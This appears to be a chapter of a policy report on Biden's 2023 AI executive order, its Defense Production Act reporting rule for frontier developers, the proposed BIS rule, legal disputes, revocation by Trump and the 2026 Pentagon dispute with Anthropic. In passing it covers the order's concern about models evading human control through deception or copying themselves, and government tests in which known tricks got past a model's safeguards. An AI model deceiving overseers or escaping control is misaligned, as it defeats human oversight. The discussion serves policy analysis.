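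| Principle | Example of a task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security | Energy Department to plan tools for testing whether models produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats | 270 days |
| Innovation and competition | National Science Foundation to start a pilot program sharing computing power and data with researchers | 90 days |
| Workers | Labor Department to publish best practices for employers | 180 days |
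| Equity and civil rights | Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by AI hiring tools | 365 days |
| Consumers, patients and students | Health department to set up a program for identifying clinical errors caused by AI | 365 days |
| Privacy | NIST to write guidelines for judging a technique that protects individuals in shared data | 365 days |
| The government's own use of AI | White House budget office to issue guidance, including a requirement for chief AI officers | 150 days |
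| Leadership abroad | Commerce Department to plan international work on AI standards | 270 days |

An official told reporters that the safety tasks had the earliest deadlines. That was true of the rule on company reports, which was due in 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing.

Only a small part of the order deals with catastrophic risk. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and its section on safety and security takes up a little over eight. Part of that section is about labeling AI-generated content and using AI to repair the government's own software. The reporting rule for frontier developers takes up less than a page, about half the space given to the provisions on visas for AI experts.

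The space a topic received in the order is a poor measure of its legal force, however. Most tasks on the list ended in a report, a plan or guidance, while the reporting rule was one of the few that directly imposed a duty on private companies. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission are outside a president's ordinary chain of command, so the order only "encouraged" them to act.

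The other measures on catastrophic risk dealt mainly with biology. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating the models. The Pentagon was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. White House science staff were to write a framework for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for genetic material that could be used to cause harm. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. This gave the government influence over a step in turning a chatbot's advice into a pathogen, whichever model the advice came from.

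The Commerce Department also had 270 days to report on models whose weights anyone can download. The drafters acknowledged both the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove the safeguards, and they left the choice of policy for later.

The breadth of the order reflected the people who had lobbied for it and the officials who would carry it out. Boak and O'Brien reported significant pressure from labor and civil rights groups, which wanted action on harms that AI was already causing. Inside the government, security officials focused on Chinese and Russian military AI, while economic officials feared that other countries would copy American rules and stifle American companies. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes POLITICO's judgment that the scale of the order suggested an attempt "to paper over the growing tension" between rival factions.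 An order that gives every faction a section is easier to agree on than one that chooses between them, and this one did not need 60 votes in the Senate.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use foundation model" is the order's term for the models covered by the reporting rule. "Dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks. To meet the definition, a model must satisfy every one of these conditions:

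- It is "trained on broad data". A model that has seen only chess games would not qualify.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The word "generally" leaves room for other methods.
- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, including its weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, so this condition excluded small models but not the leading ones.
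- It is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, to the national economy, or to public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The last condition is the most important. It covers models based on what they can do, whatever their developers intend them for, and so departs from IBM's advice to regulate only the uses of AI. The wording on easy modification also covers a model that gains a dangerous skill only after a little further training. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards for users, so a developer could not avoid the definition by training its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas.

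Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities. The reporting rule therefore applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, and used compute thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. These thresholds did not fully match the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, because one covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might not meet the definition's conditions about broad data and a wide range of contexts.

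The drafters introduced three examples of serious risk with "such as", so other risks could also count. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

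In 2016, White House officials had written that fears of superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Seven years later, Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use foundation models partly by their potential to evade human control through deception, and listed that risk alongside chemical and nuclear weapons. Its inclusion suggests that at least some officials did not regard loss of control as science fiction. The order also required developers to report any test results on a model's "self-replication or propagation", a concern that had appeared in the July commitments.

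The clause could also have a less alarming meaning, since a model might "permit" a person to evade oversight, for instance by helping a company hide records from an inspector. The mention of self-replication makes the more alarming reading more likely, because a model that copies itself is acting without anyone's help, but the drafters did not spell this out. The order's safety section gave named departments tasks and deadlines on weapons and cyberattacks, but it addressed loss of control only through general testing. At the signing, Biden spoke about hackers and about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but not about loss of control. Most likely, some of the drafters took loss of control seriously, and the officials who reviewed the text found it plausible enough to leave in. Senators later left it out of the Romney bill of December 2024.

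### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The order used a second emergency law for foreign developers. A ban on exporting advanced chips does not stop a foreign company from renting the same chips in an American data center, and the Defense Production Act reports were designed for companies building models or large computing clusters themselves. Biden turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. He relied on the emergency Obama had declared over malicious cyber activity in 2015, after Trump extended the measures under it on 19 January 2021. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose that American cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Until the department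 set its own test, that meant a model needing more than 10^26 operations and trained on a very large cluster. Within 180 days the department was also to propose that foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Biden informed Congress, as the law requires, in a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, printed as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Cloud companies had no new duty until the department finished the rules.

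### How people received the order

First reactions to the 36-page order were generally favorable. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, reported the view that the government was for once "ahead of things". A survey for the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger regulation, found that 69 percent of voters supported the order and 15 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 64 percent supported it. Few of those voters had probably read the order, so the survey mostly measured reactions to a short description.

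The order gave people who wanted controls on frontier models less than Biden's speech had promised. He said that companies would have to prove that "their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used", but the order only required reports and gave no official the power to block a release. Axios noted that it contained no licensing system, which Altman had requested in May. Security specialists were looking to Congress, and *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised the order as a major first step that Congress had to take up in the coming months.

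Civil rights groups welcomed the order's sections on discrimination and asked for more. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights praised the order and urged Congress to legislate. The American Civil Liberties Union approved of the measures against AI-enabled discrimination but worried about the sections on policing and national security. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that police and border agencies' use of AI had been one of the hardest problems inside the government.

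Industry was divided over the order. The leading developers had already promised much of what the reporting rule covered, which made it easier to accept. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association were strongly critical, and Andreessen Horowitz's partners objected on behalf of open-source developers. Some of the large AI companies were members of the trade groups, so a company could sign the commitments in July and still belong to a group that criticized the order in November.

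Democrats in Congress, including Richard Blumenthal and Ted Lieu, praised the order. Don Beyer, another sponsor of the nuclear launch bill, called it a "comprehensive strategy for responsible innovation" and said Congress still had to act. Ted Cruz saw "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". By September 2024 Republicans were using the reporting on RAND in their case against the order. In a letter to Matheny, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) objected to RAND's "outsized role" in the drafting, especially of the safety section. They argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies, and they called the government's safety standards "woke".

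## How the Defense Production Act reporting requirement worked

Biden's reporting rule for frontier developers depended on the Defense Production Act. Most of the act is about making goods, and the only section that suited the White House's purpose lets the government demand information. The rule could therefore make companies disclose what they were building, but officials could not use that section to stop them from building it.

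### The 1950 act and its surviving titles

Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service report, trace the act to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the president broad control over industry during the Second World War. Much of that control lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Harry Truman asked for new powers, and by September Congress had passed a law with seven titles. Four of them, covering requisitions, wage and price controls, labor disputes and consumer credit, lasted only until 1953. The other three are still in use:

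- Title I lets the president make companies accept defense-related orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders, and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities.
- Title III lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of essential goods.
- Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including the power to collect information from industry.

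Title I is the best-known part of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon uses it to put a priority rating on virtually all its eligible contracts, and agencies used it at least 73 times in the first year and a half of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2026, officials threatened to use it on an AI company. Biden's order relied instead on Title VII, which requires a company to answer questions but not to supply anything.

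Every power in the act must serve "national defense", a term Congress has widened since 1950. It originally meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies working on defense. It now also covers energy production, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and, since 2009, homeland security. Defending against a terrorist attack with a homemade pathogen, or a cyberattack on the power grid, would fall within the current definition even if the military were not involved.

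The act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done 53 times by 2023. When Biden signed his order, the act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. The banking committees handle renewals because the original law included credit and price controls. Biden was therefore using a power that Congress had repeatedly chosen to keep, although the members who last voted to renew it, in 2018, did not have AI chatbots in mind.

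### Section 705 and the Commerce Department's surveys

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may require reports from any person, make them keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data.

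Barack Obama delegated the section 705 power to the secretary of commerce in a 2012 executive order, and the department passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS uses the power mostly for industrial base assessments, each a study of one defense-related industry. Companies fill in a questionnaire about things like their staff, suppliers, finances and research, and BIS writes a report. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

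Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations require anyone who receives one of these surveys to answer it completely by the deadline, even if a nondisclosure agreement with a customer forbids it. BIS can grant extensions, usually of no more than two weeks, and can excuse some recipients, such as companies with no physical presence in the United States and companies less than a year old. The exemption for young companies makes sense for a small parts supplier, but it would have fit AI badly because a well-funded new lab can plan a very large model in its first year.

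If a company refuses to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt of court. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a single model, but its executives would probably take a court order and the risk of prison more seriously.

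An official who leaks the answers faces the same maximum penalty. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, and nobody may publish them unless the head of the bureau decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defense. This protection made it easier for companies to share sensitive details. It also meant that the government would probably not tell the public if a developer reported alarming test results.

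### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duties. In the Federal Register text, Biden said their purpose was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". He thus presented safety as a matter of supply, which is what the Defense Production Act covers.

One duty fell on companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to develop them. They had to give the government information on an ongoing basis about:

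- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them from theft
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. This list was narrower than the companies' July commitments, which also covered chemical and radiological risks.

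The interim duty applied only to tests that a company had already chosen to run. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a pathogen had no result to report, so a careful developer had more unfavorable results to disclose than a careless one. The order therefore relied on the July commitments and the companies' own policies to produce any results. That was reasonable for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both promised such tests, but a company that had made no promise could have reported very little.

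The other duty concerned computing clusters, which are groups of computers linked closely enough to work on one job. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not the cluster's owner was training a model.

The Commerce Department was to decide which models and clusters were large enough, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update its criteria regularly. Until then, the order set these interim thresholds:

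| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
| --- | --- |
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |

Biological sequence data record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. The threshold for models trained on them was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold, presumably because such models are much smaller than chatbots and deal directly with the material that pathogens are made of. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *The AI Executive Order*, suggested that any model above either threshold counted as a dual-use foundation model. However, a biological model could pass its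 threshold with too few parameters to meet that definition.

### Working out the thresholds

Like the data centers in Romney's bill, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model up to the main threshold if it always ran at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters are slower because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some chips fail. At a third of the maximum speed, which is plausible for a large training run of that period, the same training would take about 35 days, and at half it would take about 23.

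The table compares the thresholds with two OpenAI models, using the same cluster. Morrison Foerster took the GPT-3 figure from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4, so the table uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models.

| Training run | Operations | Time at the theoretical maximum | Time at a third of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
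| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 52 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| Main threshold | 10^26 | 11.6 days | 35 days |

Morrison Foerster estimated that such a cluster would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at 1,979 trillion operations a second each. That speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and which developers can seldom use when training a large model. Without it, an H100 runs about half as fast, so the cluster would need about 101,000 chips. The order did not specify which speed to use. When BIS proposed a permanent rule in 2024, it used the speed without sparsity, so a cluster of exactly 100,000 H100s would have been about one percent below the reporting threshold.

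A company could train a model above the main threshold on a smaller cluster. About 39,000 H100s running for 90 days at a third of their maximum speed would perform 10^26 operations. The developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The duty to report clusters was useful because officials would learn where someone could train such a model before anyone had announced a plan to do so.

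The drafters aimed the main threshold at models that did not yet exist. *Time* quoted a person at a White House briefing who recalled an official saying that the threshold would leave out current models but probably catch the next generation. Training GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the threshold amount of computation. In September 2024 BIS, citing Epoch's data, still thought that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch estimates that the first public models clearly above it, including Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI, came out in early 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. But the order also covered planned training, and the developers would have been planning or training these models while it was in force.

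Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just under the thresholds to avoid sharing sensitive information, much as Nvidia had designed a chip for China that fell slightly below the export control limit. In 2024, BIS proposed a counting rule that would close one loophole. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which BIS would count as two operations. A developer that counted it as one could have done twice as much training before reporting.

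### What the government could do with a report

A company that had reported could release its model without approval, and the order set no minimum standard for testing or security.

Officials could not have used the reporting rule to stop a model's release, even if the developer had reported that the model gave real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. They could have asked more questions, tried to persuade the company to wait, or started preparing defenses. BIS could also have considered new export restrictions. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, by Egan, Simon and colleagues, said the information could inform future controls on foreign access to such models. The Defense Production Act allows courts to issue injunctions only against violations of the act, and a company that reported truthfully would not have violated it.

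This limit came mostly from the statute. Section 705 does not authorize licensing, and Title I is mainly meant for getting things made. Title I's power to allocate materials and facilities might in theory have let a president ration computing power, but presidents have hardly used it since the Cold War, and using it to slow an industry would have been much harder to defend in court. Officials who wanted to license frontier models still needed Congress.

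The reports could still have been valuable. Most proposals for stricter rules assume that the government knows who is training which models and can interpret the test results, but in 2023 it had little experience doing either. Bullock argued that collecting the information would give BIS that experience. The reports would also have let officials learn about new models months before their public announcement.

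### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent its first survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, but a single survey could not provide information "on an ongoing basis". In September, more than ten months after the order, the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, said in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the rule would help the government keep pace with AI. The Federal Register published the full text two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

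Companies would have had to notify BIS by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A company planning a training run for September, for example, would have had to report it in April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

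The six-month period clarified the order's vague phrase about "demonstrating an intent" to develop a model. Developers would also have had to notify BIS of any AI model above the threshold, even if they considered it harmless. BIS would have asked about the subjects in the order but reserved the right to ask about others. Bullock regarded this as an extremely broad power to gather information, and companies understandably wanted limits on it.

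BIS also proposed changing the definition of a reportable cluster. The proposal raised the minimum speed of the links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some clusters. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading its chips over several linked buildings. BIS left models trained on biological data for a separate survey.

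The order had counted all the computation used to train a model, while BIS's proposal counted the computation in a "training run". BIS defined training to include both the initial stage and later fine-tuning, but did not say whether developers should add together the computation from these stages. This omission would have mattered more as developers began to use more computation in the later stages.

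BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the survey to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person.

### What companies and advocates wanted changed

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024, and many were about the amount of paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that quarterly reports were insufficiently justified and asked for annual ones. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and careful handling of the answers. Because BIS's look-ahead covered only six months, a company reporting once a year could have planned, trained and released a model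 between two reports. Reports every six months would have closed that gap in theory, but a plan made just after one report could still have been well under way by the next.

OpenAI was more concerned about what BIS might do with the information. It asked the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only for the purpose in Biden's order, ensuring the continuous availability of safe AI. BIS also decides which technologies companies may export, so a developer had reason to fear that an honest answer about a model's abilities would lead to restrictions on selling it abroad. But the government would have gained little from asking if it had promised not to act when it learned of a serious danger.

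The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, wanted a stronger rule. It asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports so that they described red-team results and safety practices more accurately (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*). It also asked for a confidential channel for company employees and a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware. The employee channel would have addressed a weakness in the rule, because BIS had no independent way to find out whether a company had left an embarrassing test out of its report.

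In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar, who had argued against alarm at the eighth Senate forum, objected to relying on compute thresholds. ITIF warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that having to track ownership and security could discourage open-source developers, whose contributors often work informally and in several countries. It asked for adjusted requirements. Few volunteers were likely to be affected, since reaching 10^26 operations takes an enormous budget. The objection is stronger for a large company that publishes its model weights, because asking who possesses them makes little sense once anyone can download a copy.

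### Whether the act allowed it

Prominent Republican officials and other critics argued for months after the signing that Biden had used the Defense Production Act unlawfully. Their basic objection was that Congress had written the act to get military goods made, and Biden was using it in peacetime to supervise the safety of a commercial technology. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, made this case in its comment on the proposed rule and described the act as an emergency statute.

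Concerns about section 705 predate the 2023 order. After signing a renewal of the act in 1992, George H. W. Bush complained that collecting data under the section in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. In 2021 Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted that using it to question AI companies would meet "challenge and controversy", though he thought its authority was strong.

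Bullock agreed with Baker about the authority. He argued that nothing in the act limits section 705 to emergencies or weapons production, and that presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking Chinese purchases of American chip companies. These examples show that the act covers more than military production, but they are weaker precedents for the AI reporting requirement than they seem, because Congress put specific provisions on energy and foreign takeovers into the act and none on AI safety.

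Much would have depended on whether the reports were "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. BIS argued that they were. It pointed out that manufacturers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and that the most capable models could improve their products. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, in case it had to encourage more. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because accidents in military use could kill people, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. It needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare for enemies who used the models to develop weapons.

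The early steps are ordinary industrial policy, and a court would probably have accepted them. The last step is harder to connect with an industrial survey, since testing whether a model can copy itself reveals little about the country's capacity to produce military equipment. The government's best answer would have been that the wider definition of national defense includes homeland security, which covers preparing for a biological attack. The government would also have had to defend a survey with no end date, when BIS's earlier surveys had mostly been one-time studies. But Section 705 lets the president require reports and record-keeping "by regulation", which suits a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire.

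Opponents could also have relied on the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. A challenger could have pointed out that Congress had debated AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none of the main ones, so the president appeared to have made a decision that Congress was still considering. The gridlock that was one reason for using an old statute could thus have become an argument against using it. The government could have replied that the rule only collected information, from at most 15 companies, under a section whose whole purpose is collecting information. That reply seems the stronger argument as long as BIS did nothing more, but it would have been much weaker if BIS had tried to turn the reports into a system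 of permission.

An AI developer could also have challenged the reporting requirement as compelled speech under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. In September 2024, days before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a California law that required such companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could have compared its red-team reports with the reports California required, but the comparison is weak because California's were for publication and concerned politically disputed categories, while BIS would have collected mostly technical facts and kept them confidential.

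No court decided any of these questions, and no company appears to have sued over the reporting requirement. Bullock thought that any lawsuit would probably have to come from a lab subject to the rule, and none seemed inclined to bring one. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for changes without objecting to mandatory reporting itself. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration abandoned it.

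Trump revoked Biden's order 101 days after the comment period closed, before BIS had issued a final rule. BIS had planned to add the reporting requirement to its survey regulations as section 702.7, but in July 2026 those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in *Title 15* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

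## What the order achieved before it was revoked, and what replaced it

The Biden administration reported that federal agencies met every deadline in the executive order. The order required nearly 150 actions from 50 federal entities, by MeriTalk's count. In January 2024, after the first 90 days, the White House listed nearly 30 of them as complete, including three finished early. In July the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had finished the 270-day tasks on time. In October the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put the year's total at more than one hundred completed actions.

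The agencies reported their own progress, and finishing a task usually meant publishing a document. Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024), for instance, lists the draft rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies among the early results. The Commerce Department met its deadline because Biden had asked only for a proposal. But it did not issue a final rule before he left office, so no cloud company had to report a foreign customer under it. The number of completed tasks is good evidence that agencies took the order seriously, but not of how much it changed what AI companies did.

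### What developers told the government

On 29 January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information". Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) described the early work as an effort to draw companies into regulation "absent binding law", though companies were legally required to answer the DPA survey.

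The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent that survey only three days earlier, so the announcement probably described questions that companies had received but not yet answered. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) presented the announcement alongside the order's list of reportable matters, but neither Mintz nor the White House named a company that had reported.

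The public has learned almost nothing from the survey, because BIS treats the answers as confidential and published no summary of them. Most of the answers in early 2024 would have concerned planned training and large computing clusters, because hardly any model then in use had passed the order's threshold. BIS later called the survey a pilot. Officials may have learned from it which questions to ask, but nobody outside the government can tell whether an answer ever changed a decision.

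### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute, which the order did not mention, did the government's best-known work on frontier models. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while Britain was hosting an international summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, which was already writing the order's testing guidelines. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on the order as a White House adviser.

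On 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline, NIST published a companion to its risk framework that described 12 risks of generative AI, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also published the institute's draft guidance on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models, which advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the weights from theft, and measure the danger before release. Both documents were voluntary. The institute issued a second draft of the misuse guidance in January 2025, but Trump revoked the order before the guidance was final. Developers therefore probably never had to report more than the results of tests they had already chosen to run.

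In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agreements' central term, which gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or require anyone to publish the results.

The institute published some results from tests it ran with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The Claude tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The public learned about the government's testing of frontier models in this period through these voluntary agreements, not through the compulsory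 survey.

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the executive order had required officials to draft. According to the Commerce Department, the memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the center of government-wide testing of advanced models and let it work with intelligence agencies. It told the institute to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, but the companies could refuse.

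The table separates the order's own tasks from measures that the administration announced beside it.

| Measure | Date | Did the order require it? | Effect on AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | No | Voluntary guidance and tests |
| BIS survey of developers | January 2024 | Yes | Compulsory answers |
| Rule on foreign cloud customers | January 2024 | Yes, as a proposal | None before a final rule |
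| NIST companion on generative AI | July 2024 | Yes | Voluntary guidance |
| Apple joins the voluntary commitments | July 2024 | No | A promise |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | No | Voluntary early access |
| National security memorandum | October 2024 | Yes, as a draft | Duties for agencies only |

### Money and staff

The institute was given new responsibilities before it had matching funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024, far less than a leading developer might spend on a single training run. The administration asked for nearly $50 million more for the following year, but Congress had not finished that year's spending bills when Biden left office.

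The order pressed agencies to recruit AI specialists using hiring powers they already had. Agencies could not match what AI companies paid, because Congress controls federal pay. The president also could not guarantee that the institute would last. The Senate committee's bill to write it into law expired with the 118th Congress, leaving the institute's future to the next commerce secretary.

### Revocation

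The Republican Party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". After Trump won the election, Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024) noted that he might well withdraw the order.

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, when it had been in force for 448 days. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, canceled dozens of Biden's orders and listed the AI order on a single line. Trump described them all as the product of "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and gave no reason specific to AI.

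Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

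Several parts of Biden's policy came through the review, some under new names:

- The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary work with companies, with more emphasis on national security and on foreign models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- Agencies kept their chief AI officers. Trump's budget office replaced Biden's guidance on the government's own use of AI in April 2025, but preserved the post and much of the procedure for riskier uses.
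- NIST's risk framework remained available, although the action plan asked the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.
- Officials were still supposed to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but in May 2025 Trump told them to revise or replace the framework for doing it.

The reporting requirement ended, but Obama's 2012 order delegating the legal power behind it to the commerce secretary was still in effect. Trump's secretary could therefore have sent the survey again without a new order, but there is no public sign that he did.

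### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Thirteen months later the Trump administration itself threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company, Anthropic. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had ordered that within 180 days all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

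The next day, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, under which the government can order a company to supply it. Biden had used Title VII, to ask companies questions. The government routinely uses Title I to put its orders ahead of other customers', but its powers to make a company accept a contract, or to allocate services on conditions the president chooses, are largely untested.

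Whether Title I could have compelled Anthropic to comply depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude as it was, without the contract's restrictions, the government could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms, and the act's language about conditions would support that argument. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product and that it offered nobody Claude without them. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the act's wording arguably favored the government here. Charlie Bullock, who had analyzed Biden's reporting rule, thought neither side had "a slam dunk".

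A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the former judge Jamie Baker has argued that if Congress meant to let the government make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Rozenshtein compared the demand to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to allow. The FBI had a weaker statute than the Pentagon would have had, but judges might still be reluctant to force a company to build something at odds with its own product. The demand might also have violated the First Amendment if choosing how to train a model is a kind of editorial judgment, which the courts have not settled.

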